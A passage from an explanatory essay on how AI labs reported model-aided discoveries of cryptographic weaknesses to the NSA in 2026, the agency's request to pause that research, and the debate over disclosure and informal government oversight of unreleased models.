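All these plans depend on the government knowing where the dangerous work is. In 2026 private laboratories found some of it while testing their own models. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, that they were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei reports that these conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months. The companies believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, but had not done so.

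The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and continue it only in tightly defined teams that worked closely with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, VandeHei writes. On 2 December, US security agencies publicly urged organisations to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

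Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed part of the story in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses promptly, consulted the government about what to disclose, and restricted access to the findings. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the papers on lattice cryptography that Anthropic had published on 30 November. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

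It is less clear whether the companies paused. The statement did not announce a pause, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reports that the companies appeared to confirm they were still running encryption tests. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied.

The companies argued that slowing legitimate research "will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". They also test their models before release to find out what they can do, and an early discovery gives defenders time to act. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom they cite, argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing down, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

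Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports their argument, since a third laboratory could probably do the same. But their argument is weaker if the concern is theft. If China would need two years to make the discovery itself but could steal it in two months, a pause could give defenders valuable time. Small, closely guarded teams would reduce the risk of theft while letting the research continue, and that part of the NSA's request fits well with the companies' own restrictions on access.

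The government had no contractual right to stop the work, but its requests still influenced the companies. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. The companies had also seen what happened to Anthropic when it refused the Pentagon. Such informal pressure works quickly, but outsiders can't tell which models the government stopped or whether it had good reasons.

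If the government had owned the laboratories, it could have ordered a pause and verified it. It could also have kept the weaknesses secret and used them for spying, because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. In this case, the NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies expected. Two rival companies already had the evidence, so the agency would have struggled to keep the secret for long anyway.
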